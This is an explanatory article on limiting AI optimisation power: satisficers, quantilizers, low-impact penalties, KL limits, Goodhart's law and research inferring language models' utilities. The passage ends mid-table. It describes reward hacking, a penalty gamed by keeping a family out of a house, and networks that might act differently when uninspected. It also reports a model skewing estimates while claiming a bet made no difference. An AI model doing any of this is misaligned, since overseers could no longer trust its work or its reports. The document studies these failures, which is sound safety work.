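# Limiting optimisation power as a safeguard for AI systems short of superhuman strength

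## What it means to limit optimisation power

Limits on optimisation power are a family of proposed safeguards for AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong. The designers leave the goal as it is and restrict how hard the system pursues it. The usual illustration comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. The AI should do that and then stop, without going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars or improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

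Giving the AI a more modest goal helps less than one might expect. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car earns nothing. The AI still cannot be certain that the first car is pink, since sensors can fail and paint can peel. As Arbital points out, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks a plan with a 0.999 chance, and the AI can nearly always raise the probability slightly by using more resources, for example by painting a spare car. An AI that always takes the highest-scoring plan will therefore keep using more resources, even though its goal is small and clear. Soft optimisation, the central idea in this family of safeguards, replaces the rule "take the highest-scoring plan".

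### Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, it might give 1 to a world with a pink car in it and 0 to a world without one. An expected utility maximiser weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with even chances of losing €10 or winning €20, which is worth €5 on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average falls to zero, so a person who cares only about money prefers the even gamble. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that may come up, such as "paint until the car is covered, and if the tin runs out, buy another".

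True utility covers everything a system's designers or users want. Designers seldom have a function that captures it, so the system pursues a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market. Its owners also want the market to survive, but the proxy includes only profit, so the maximiser doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

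Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target. For example, a school judged by its exam results starts to teach to the exam. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. The distinction matters for safety because useless effort only wastes money. Overoptimisation is the harmful stage, when the proxy score is still rising but true utility is already falling.

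Many proxies come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards those that receive more. For example, a program can learn to play a video game using only the score. The reward can also come from a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score outputs. People say which of two chatbot answers they prefer, the network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward.

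*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the video game to show how such a proxy fails. If the learner finds a glitch that yields a huge score, it will exploit the glitch instead of playing the game its programmers had in mind. Scoring well by a route the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. A better learner finds more glitches, so making the system more capable can make it worse at what people cared about.

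### How to measure a push

Optimisation power is how far a system can move outcomes away from what ordinary behaviour would produce and towards what its goal ranks highly. A system that could turn every car on Earth pink has far more optimisation power than a house painter who can turn one car pink, regardless of their goals.

Optimisation power is hard to quantify. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody yet knew how to regularise an algorithm against "optimizing too hard", because nobody knew how to measure optimisation. Researchers have since used working measures. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, uses the strength of regularisation in training, which is how strongly the training method restrains a policy from purely pursuing reward.

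Another approach measures how far a system departs from a base distribution of ordinary, trusted behaviour, and limits that distance. For a trading system, the base distribution could be all the trades a human trader might make, each weighted by its likelihood. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of starting from such a distribution with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but someone who searches the whole heap for some odd property might pick the rotten one every time.

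KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is an average measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If B is the base distribution and P is the system's actual behaviour, then

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x)/B(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions x. Take a fair coin as the base. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is about 0.53 bits away from it, and a coin that always lands heads is exactly 1 bit away. Because the measure is an average, a small value can hide a rare and drastic change. Suppose trusted behaviour includes some action only once in 10³⁰ tries, and the system takes that action once in a hundred. If the rest of its behaviour keeps its usual proportions, the divergence is only about 0.9 bits, less than for the coin that always lands heads.

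### Soft optimisation, capability limits and low impact

It is useful to distinguish three ways of keeping the car-painting AI from causing harm, because they fail for different reasons. Writers on AI safety often conflate them.

Soft optimisation is any method that deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring option. The system could optimise further, but its own decision rule makes it stop. In most of the literature, the term is "mild optimisation", and Arbital lists a dozen or so other suggestions, including "optimehzation".

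The simplest soft optimiser is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option scoring above a set threshold, such as a 95% chance that the car ends up pink. This rule permits the AI to paint the car and stop, but it also permits a plan that turns whole planets into pink cars, since that plan clears 95% too. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with the goal of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan a clever system considers may be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan would meet the threshold.

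A quantilizer closes some of this gap. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. With q set to 0.01, for example, it could draw a thousand ways in which a human painter might do the job, in proportion to how likely painters are to use them. It would then rank them by the chance that the car ends up pink and choose one of the top ten at random. Painters almost never try to convert planets, so the drastic plan is almost never in the thousand, however well it would score. The drawback is that a brilliant and harmless plan that no painter would think of is missing too. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and Taylor's guarantee about expected harm depends on that cap.

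A capability limit is a restriction on what a system can know, search or do, whatever its goal. A car-painting AI with one tin of paint and no way to order more, for example, lacks the means to paint on a galactic scale. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists several proposed limits: an oracle that can only answer questions, an AI in a sealed box, an AI that never models human minds in much detail, and an AI that never learns what is in your basement. Other capability limits are accidental. According to Taylor and colleagues, many systems in 2016 were mild optimisers simply because they lacked the resources to optimise harder.

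Makers of computer games such as chess often deliberately cap how many moves ahead the program can search, because an unrestricted program would easily beat their customers. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a response to a goal that is hard to specify, "challenge the human player, but not too much". The programmers leave winning as the program's goal and limit how well it can play, rather than writing the harder goal into the program.

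A weak chess program and a strong one designed to limit its play may make the same moves, but they behave differently on a faster computer. A program limited only by slow hardware plays better, with no change to its code. A quantilizer with the same q and base distribution gets better at ranking its options, but it still samples from the top fraction q of the same distribution of ordinary behaviour.

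Low impact, the other idea in the mix, puts a price on side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the system's utility as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the assigned task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Designers cap u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no achievement at the task can outweigh an enormous R. R compares the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. The start signal might travel along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, which gives the AI a real "off" case to reason about. One version of R tracks a huge list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI could not seize much power without disturbing some of them.

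*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the idea to a household robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. To prevent this, the designers could penalise changes to the room or give the robot a limited budget of impact.

A low-impact system may still optimise as hard as it can, including on the impact penalty. Suppose its task is to build a house with as little impact as possible. A family that moves in will live differently for years, and all of that counts as impact. Taylor and colleagues observe that the system could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out. The penalty is a proxy, like the task objective, and can be exploited in the same way. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls the approach promising at least in the medium term but finds that researchers have trouble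 even defining it. Arbital recommends combining a small task, an impact penalty, and an optimiser that does not pursue tiny further gains on either.

### Where each limit acts

Satisficing and quantilizing change the choice rule, which turns a system's scores into a decision. Other soft methods work during training. Engineers may stop a training run early, which Taylor and colleagues class as ad-hoc mild optimisation, or subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the system's KL divergence from its base distribution.

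Developers can also limit optimisation power by restricting search at run time. In best-of-n, a developer draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a smaller n applies less optimisation pressure. The cap on a chess program's search depth also restricts search at run time. It works as a capability limit, but its makers impose it for the reasons that motivate soft optimisation, and Taylor and colleagues discuss it under that heading. Other capability limits restrict the actions a system can take, for example by denying it a network connection or a bank account, or by allowing it to output only text.

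A low-impact penalty is part of the goal, so it affects any procedure that uses the goal, in training or at run time. It does not change how strongly that procedure optimises.

### From satisficing to quantilizers

The idea of stopping at "good enough" goes back at least to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a memorandum that the economist Herbert Simon wrote at the RAND Corporation. Simon considered a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The man must answer each offer before he sees the next, so he takes the first that reaches his threshold. That threshold can rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't. A chess player likewise looks for a good move without finding the best one. Simon later called this satisficing.

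Simon was describing creatures with limited brains. People satisfice, in his words, "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). AI safety researchers wanted the stopping rule even for machines that might be able to maximize. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing agents in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and acknowledged the flaw that the paper-clip order exposes.

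A related idea is to limit the job the AI is given. Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system competent across most kinds of work) describes an AI that carries out human orders of limited scope, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Such an AI needs only as much power as its tasks demand, whereas an AI that runs the world on its own judgement would presumably improve itself without limit. The entry suggests that building a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

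Taylor's 2015 quantilizer paper gave the stopping rule a mathematical form. MIRI presented it as a formal version of satisficing and acknowledged that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and behaves poorly when the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. Avoiding extraordinary strategies also means losing some of the benefit of a very capable machine. A year later, Taylor and colleagues listed mild optimisation among eight research topics and called it "a wide-open field of study". Work has continued since, mostly in essays and small projects. *Mild optimization*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists posts on the theme from 2011 to January 2026.

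### Whether a temporary limit is worth having

Taylor and colleagues, who helped propose these safeguards, also raise the strongest doubt about them. They reject, as a long-term answer, any solution that depends on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Capability limits clearly do poorly by that standard. Soft optimisation does better, though a strong enough agent might not remain a soft optimiser, for instance if it builds a maximiser to do the work for it.

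Limits may still be useful for moderately strong systems. Armstrong and Levinstein expect a not very powerful AI told to filter spam to do just that, but worry that a powerful one would shut down the internet. *Embedded Agency* sorts Goodhart's law into four forms and argues that, roughly speaking, they appear one after another as optimisation power rises, with deliberate manipulation of the proxy by other agents coming last. If that is right, there may be a middle range in which a system is strong enough to damage true utility by optimising its proxy but too weak to defeat a limit on how hard it optimises. Both arguments are informal, and neither indicates how wide this range would be.

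The purpose-built designs, most notably quantilizers, are also unused in deployed AI systems. Developers instead use looser relatives, such as KL penalties, early stopping and caps on search, which they often adopted for reasons that had little to do with preventing catastrophe. Limits on optimisation power may still be worth having if they fail against very strong systems and the purpose-built designs remain unused. Showing this would require evidence that overoptimisation already does harm at moderate strength, and that the harm prevented by limiting a system outweighs the useful work lost.

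## Why the utility function is out of direct reach

If designers could give an AI their true utility function, they would not need to limit its optimisation power, because every gain in its score would be a real gain. But nobody can write down true utility in a form that a machine could calculate with. Even if they could, a modern AI system has no obvious place to put such a function. Developers train a neural network until it behaves well, and the finished network contains no explicit utility function that they could read, cap or edit.

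The difference matters for soft optimisation because a quantilizer tolerates a flawed proxy but needs an explicit one to rank options. It addresses designers' inability to write down what they want. It is much less clear how to apply it to a network whose goals, if it has any, nobody has written down.

### Broad and narrow utility functions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth presents the designers' problem as a dilemma. Decision theory advises people to maximise a utility function, but they have to choose between a broad one and a narrow one. A broad utility function is sensitive to many features of the world and can plausibly capture what people value, but nobody can write it out and make decisions with it. A narrow one depends on only a few features, such as money. People can write it down and use it, but for most of them it leaves out much of what matters.

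For the car-painting AI, a narrow utility function might measure only the area of pink paint on the car. A broad one would also have to account for the neighbour's fence, the fumes, the owner's savings and the chance that the owner will later regret the colour. It would also have to specify how much each of these matters relative to the others, such as the condition of the fence compared with that of the car.

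Measurement is the main difficulty in Neth's account. People care about health, for example, but they can more easily count steps. A utility function built from what people can measure can therefore omit features that matter. It can also include every feature but weight them wrongly, as when someone adds up happiness and beauty because nobody knows how to trade one against the other. Or it can track something that tends to accompany the goal but may stop doing so once a system optimises the measure.

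Neth argues that maximising a narrow utility function eventually does harm, provided that the features it neglects matter enough that driving one to its minimum would leave the world worse than it is now. This is compatible with a proxy doing good for a while. The argument also doesn't require a single correct utility function with exact numbers, as long as some states of the world are better than others.

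Decision theorists may have a way to avoid writing down the utility function, since they often derive it from preferences. They prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising some utility function. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water as well. Neth objects that the axioms don't restrict what an agent values, so an AI that wants to paint the whole planet pink can satisfy all of them.

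Designers could instead have the AI learn what people want by watching them. Neth doubts that this is easier than building a good proxy because, under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function.

### Behaviour is compatible with any goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses well, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out their goals and their mistakes at the same time.

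Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all of the person's rationality and biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so more data could not help. The behaviour still cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

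Suppose a painter covers a car in pink except for one grey patch on the door. What he did is consistent with wanting an entirely pink car and being careless, wanting exactly this pattern and painting it flawlessly, or wanting the car to stay grey and being so bad at getting what he wants that he did nearly the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that telling the observer to prefer simple explanations does not rule out the third story, which most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy π, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations are about that short, such as that the person cares about nothing and follows π blindly, or that he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does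 and 0 for anything else. A realistic account, with particular tastes and biases, needs a longer program. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the story about the painter who loves grey, adds little more than a couple of minus signs to the program.

These results about simplicity are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. The practical danger is still severe, because whatever an AI does based on its guess, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

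People do manage to work out each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. For example, someone who sees the painter kick over a tin and swear assumes that he didn't mean to spill it. Designers would have to build such assumptions into an AI system, and the assumptions could be wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind an AI that studies humans, but their mathematics applies to any policy, so it also covers humans who study an AI. A developer cannot deduce a network's goals from its outputs alone, just as the employer cannot deduce the painter's goals from his work alone.

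### The training reward is not the network's goal

Choosing the reward for a network does not necessarily tell developers what the network's goal is. Developers of a traditional chess program do know roughly what its goal is, because the program contains an evaluation function, a piece of code that scores positions, and chooses moves by that score. A programmer can open the file and change the function.

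A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During reinforcement learning, a separate program calculates the reward, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. When training ends, the network can run without the reward program, using the weights that produced well-rewarded behaviour in the situations that came up in training.

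Many different networks could meet that description. If developers reward a network for pink paint on cars, they might get one that aims for pink paint, one that aims to please whoever inspects the cars, or one that has many painting habits but no real goal. All three earn the same reward as long as they behave the same way in training, but they may behave differently when no one is inspecting the cars.

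The same distinction holds for chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that a reward model is a kind of utility for guiding generated text, but warn against confusing it with the language model's own values.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models' preferences diverge from what training rewards. The researchers gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a tedious job, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. Nearly all of them also favoured questions whose ideal answers resembled what models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for tedious work and has little to do with these "leisure"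 topics.

These results are suggestive, but they did not come from varying the training and observing the effect. An aversion to long, dull lists could still come from some part of the training that nobody outside the companies knows about. The results fit the case for separating reward from goal, but that case rests mainly on how training works.

### Utilities inferred from language models' choices

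Researchers have nevertheless tried to recover utility functions from what language models choose. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, over and over, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), which gives

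P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts a standardised gap into a probability. If two outcomes each have a spread of 1 and their averages differ by 1, for example, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. A computer then finds the values of μ and σ that best match the choices.

The fit was surprisingly good for large models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that compute a number from a network's internal activity, and these could predict the fitted utilities. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

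Large models have consistent rankings, at least when asked to rank things. Later experiments give mixed results on whether these rankings drive what the models do elsewhere.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could have written better and the judges could have noticed.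 A utility function that doesn't affect effort is a poor target for a safeguard to cap.

By contrast, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that most models tilted factual estimates to some degree when the answer decided whether money went to a good cause. The user asked for an estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just on the charitable side of a 40 million threshold, while repeatedly asserting that the bet made no difference. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

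Values affect behaviour in some settings, although Betley and colleagues report that the biases are often small. They inferred several of the values from the same kind of behaviour the values were supposed to explain, and they acknowledge the risk of attributing the wrong values.

Context also changes how much a model values one outcome relative to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in different settings, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another did. For the median pair of outcomes, a model's highest rate was 2.47 times its lowest. This matters for decisions that involve risk, because an agent that weighs probabilities needs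 to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

Armstrong and Mindermann identified a further difficulty. A model that makes a selfish move in a game may be selfish or may have failed to plan ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates models' preferences together with their mistakes, such as short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat the previous move. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tests did not consistently predict behaviour in three games about shared resources, but a joint description fitted to one game did help predict behaviour in the others. This is progress, but it depends on which mistakes the researchers chose to allow, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions about the planner are unavoidable.

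Researchers can also look inside the network, which the 2017 theorem does not cover. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, they could also control the choice between two tasks by adding the direction to the activity at one task's words and subtracting it at the other's. The model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on whether they added or subtracted the direction at that task's words.

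Some things in a network can therefore be read or edited, but the direction is a long way from a utility function. Under the model's usual helpful persona, harmless tasks scored higher on it than harmful ones, and the order flipped when the researchers told the model to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences underlying all the personas. Steering the model along the direction also overrode its refusals of harmful requests. A developer who capped this quantity would be limiting something whose meaning depends on the character the model is playing.

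Inferred utilities are useful for auditing. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, a bias its developers presumably did not intend. They also report a preliminary method for shifting a model's utilities towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias. But these results do not yet give developers a utility function that stays the same across contexts, governs what the model does and can be capped safely.

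### Maximising an average over possible utility functions

Perhaps the AI does not need the right utility function, as long as it accounts for its uncertainty about which one is right. It could assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and choose the plan with the highest expected utility. The car-painting AI might give a 70% chance to "the owner cares only about the car" and 30% to "the owner also cares about the neighbour's fence". It would then mask the fence before spraying, because masking loses little utility if the first is true and gains a lot if the second is.

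This is the strongest alternative to soft optimisation, because with the right beliefs it works. To see why, it helps to look at how proxies mislead a maximiser even when they are fair. Suppose the proxy score U of each plan is its true value V plus an error E:

U = V + E.

Suppose also that the errors average out to zero. If a hundred plans all have a true value of 0, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score expects about 2.5 and gets 0, because that plan is simply the one whose value was overestimated the most.

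An agent that knows how the plans and errors arise can correct for this. It replaces each score with the average true value of plans with that score, written E[V | U]. In the example this average is 0 for every plan, so high scores do not mislead the agent. More generally, if the agent's beliefs are right, the plan it chooses is worth, on average, exactly what it expects. The plan may still turn out badly through bad luck, but it was the best choice given what the agent knew.

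A slightly richer example shows how much depends on the beliefs being right. An agent considers a thousand plans whose true values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy measures nine hundred familiar plans with a typical error of 1 and a hundred unfamiliar ones with a typical error of 10. The agent cannot tell which are which. The table compares the average true value of plans with a given score with the value an agent would expect if it wrongly believed that all thousand were familiar.

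| Proxy score | Average true value | Value expected under the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

True value rises with the score up to a little over 3 and then falls sharply, because almost every plan with a very high score is an unfamiliar one with a large error. The agent with the right beliefs chooses a plan that scores about 3 and rejects those with much higher scores, so from the outside it looks like a soft optimiser. The agent with the wrong belief takes the top-scoring plan, which typically scores about 25. It expects a value of 12.5 and gets 0.25 on average.

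The wrong belief is almost harmless for scores of 1 and 2, so an agent that could find only ordinary plans would hardly notice its mistake. The damage comes when an agent searches widely enough to reach the scores where the belief is badly wrong, which tend to be the scores the designers have the least data about.

The agent's estimate of E[V | U] is also a proxy, for the estimate that a perfectly informed agent would make. If the agent maximises it hard, Goodhart's law applies again, this time to the estimate. The designers could add a further layer of beliefs about how wrong the first layer might be, but they would have to get those beliefs right too.

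Averaging can also fail even when the true utility function is among the candidates. Suppose the true function has a probability of 40%, and two rivals have 30% each. One plan is a compromise that scores 0.55 on all three functions. Another scores 1 on both rivals and 0 on the true function. The compromise averages 0.55 and the other plan averages 0.6, so the agent chooses the plan that is worthless according to the true function. In general, a candidate is safe from being sacrificed this way only if it has more than half of the probability.

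In practice the candidates would probably overlap, because they would all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. A plan that was terrible under one would often be bad under the others. But they would agree most about familiar plans, where people have given feedback, and a strong optimiser has reason to search among unusual plans, which offer more room for extreme scores.

The agent could also ask questions before doing anything unusual. This is a good reason to want an uncertain agent, and asking may prevent most of the trouble with a moderately capable one. Eventually, however, further questions no longer seem worth asking, and the agent may be unable to collect evidence that distinguishes some of the hypotheses. It then maximises whatever mixture is left. Designers could change the rule, for example by multiplying the candidates' scores so that a zero on any of them rules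 out a plan. That would save the compromise in the example, but it still relies on the list containing something close to the true utility function.

Soft optimisation requires less of the designers because they only have to state that they trust ordinary behaviour more than extreme scores, not how the proxy fails.

### What developers can control without the utility function

Developers cannot reach true utility and cannot reliably find or edit a network's goals, but they can control several things that affect how hard a system optimises.

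Developers can control how outputs are sampled. In best-of-n sampling, they can change both n and the proxy, since both are outside the network. Selection makes no output more than n times as likely as it was before. Developers could also pick at random from the top tenth of the outputs instead of keeping the best, which would approximate a quantilizer with the network's ordinary output as its base distribution.

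Developers can control a trained model's distance from its base model without knowing either model's utility function. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so developers can run both models on the same text and compare their probabilities. This gives an estimate of the KL divergence between the models, which developers can penalise during training.

People can control how long a system is trained. Neth describes a strategy of "chill optimization", in which people optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is going up or down, which is much less than they would need to know to write out the utility function. Even this can be hard to tell, because the harm may be delayed or things may be getting worse for unrelated reasons. Neth adds that with a deployed AI the strategy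 also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

Finally, developers can control the search budget, such as how long a model may reason before it answers or how many steps an agent may take. This does not reduce the optimisation that has already shaped the weights.

With these controls, developers can approximate some designs in a neural network but cannot apply them as written. A satisficer needs an explicit score to compare with its threshold, and a low-impact agent needs a utility function from which to subtract the impact penalty. Developers can include the penalty in the training reward, but a network that earned reward under the penalty may still cause side effects in new situations.

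The approximate quantilizer has a similar gap. It limits how strongly the developer selects for the reward model's mistakes, but every output it chooses from still comes from a network that may be pursuing a goal of its own. If a model writes a thousand business plans and puts the same hidden flaw in all of them, choosing at random from the top tenth will not remove it. Taylor's guarantee assumes a base distribution that people have reason to trust, and the sampling rule does not give them a reason to trust a capable network.

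## Proofs about when harder optimisation does harm

A flawed proxy does little damage if its errors are small for every option the system could choose. Write V(π) for the true utility of a policy π and U(π) for its proxy score on the same scale. Suppose that the two never differ by more than some amount ε:

|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε for every available policy π.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show that maximising the proxy then costs at most 2ε of true utility. Call the truly best policy b and the policy with the highest proxy score p. Then

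V(b) ≤ U(b) + ε ≤ U(p) + ε ≤ V(p) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because p has the top proxy score, and the other two hold because the proxy's error is limited. Suppose the car's owner would rate each way of painting it from 0 to 100, and the proxy is never off by more than 3 points. At worst, the AI picks a plan worth 84 over one worth 90 because the proxy scores both at 87. Searching through more plans can't push the loss above these 6 points, so there is little reason to limit the search.

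Harder optimisation is therefore dangerous only if the errors are larger for the options it finds. Developers can measure the error on the options they test, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even if this error looks small, it may be much larger for the policies an optimiser finds.

In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cymbalista, Harwood, Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research examine how much can go wrong between the tested options. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI gives the first three outcomes the same values as people do but gives the crash 1.0, so with enough optimisation power it will crash the trains.

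The problem persists when the possible states form a continuum. Suppose developers ensure that the AI's values are within a tiny tolerance of human values on all but a tiny fraction of states. The Dovetail researchers prove that some value function meets this condition and still leads to the worst possible state. It closely follows human values almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the state people like least. A strong optimiser would find the spike, even though a random sample of states would almost certainly miss it.

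A limit on the largest error would rule out the most severe cases, but the Dovetail researchers doubt that anyone can guarantee such a limit, since a small local change in either value function can alter the largest error drastically. They also acknowledge proving only that such value functions exist. The spike is an unnatural construction, and nobody knows how often training would produce anything like it. They report that an estimate based on the assumption that simpler value functions are more likely could be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

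### Features the proxy leaves out

Large errors arise more naturally when a proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that compete for limited resources, and people want more of every feature. In its example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement.

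In a simulation of this example, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell as the system took resources away from diversity and well-being. The same happened when any other pair of features was used as the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, so the earlier state was not final.

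This need not be bad, since the omitted features might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without true utility falling below any given level. Under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy pushes true utility arbitrarily low if an omitted feature can fall far enough. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote in 2020 that the result roughly means an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space of possible states contains an arbitrarily bad region.

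Neth considers Compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a feature's lowest possible value may not be very low, in which case maximising the proxy may do no harm. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too. He replaces it with two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every achievable state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
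- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today.

A system that fully maximises the proxy fails to reach the best achievable state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves the world worse than it was at the start if Actual Balance holds.

Neth illustrates the conditions with a world that has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and limited resources require that

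2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6 and the cost is 16, which leaves some resources unused. The model doesn't specify which route the system takes. Suppose it first uses up the spare resources and then moves along the resource limit, trading beauty for happiness.

| State | Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True utility |
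|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Best achievable | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Further along the limit | 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| Further along the limit | 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| Further along the limit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Further along the limit | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

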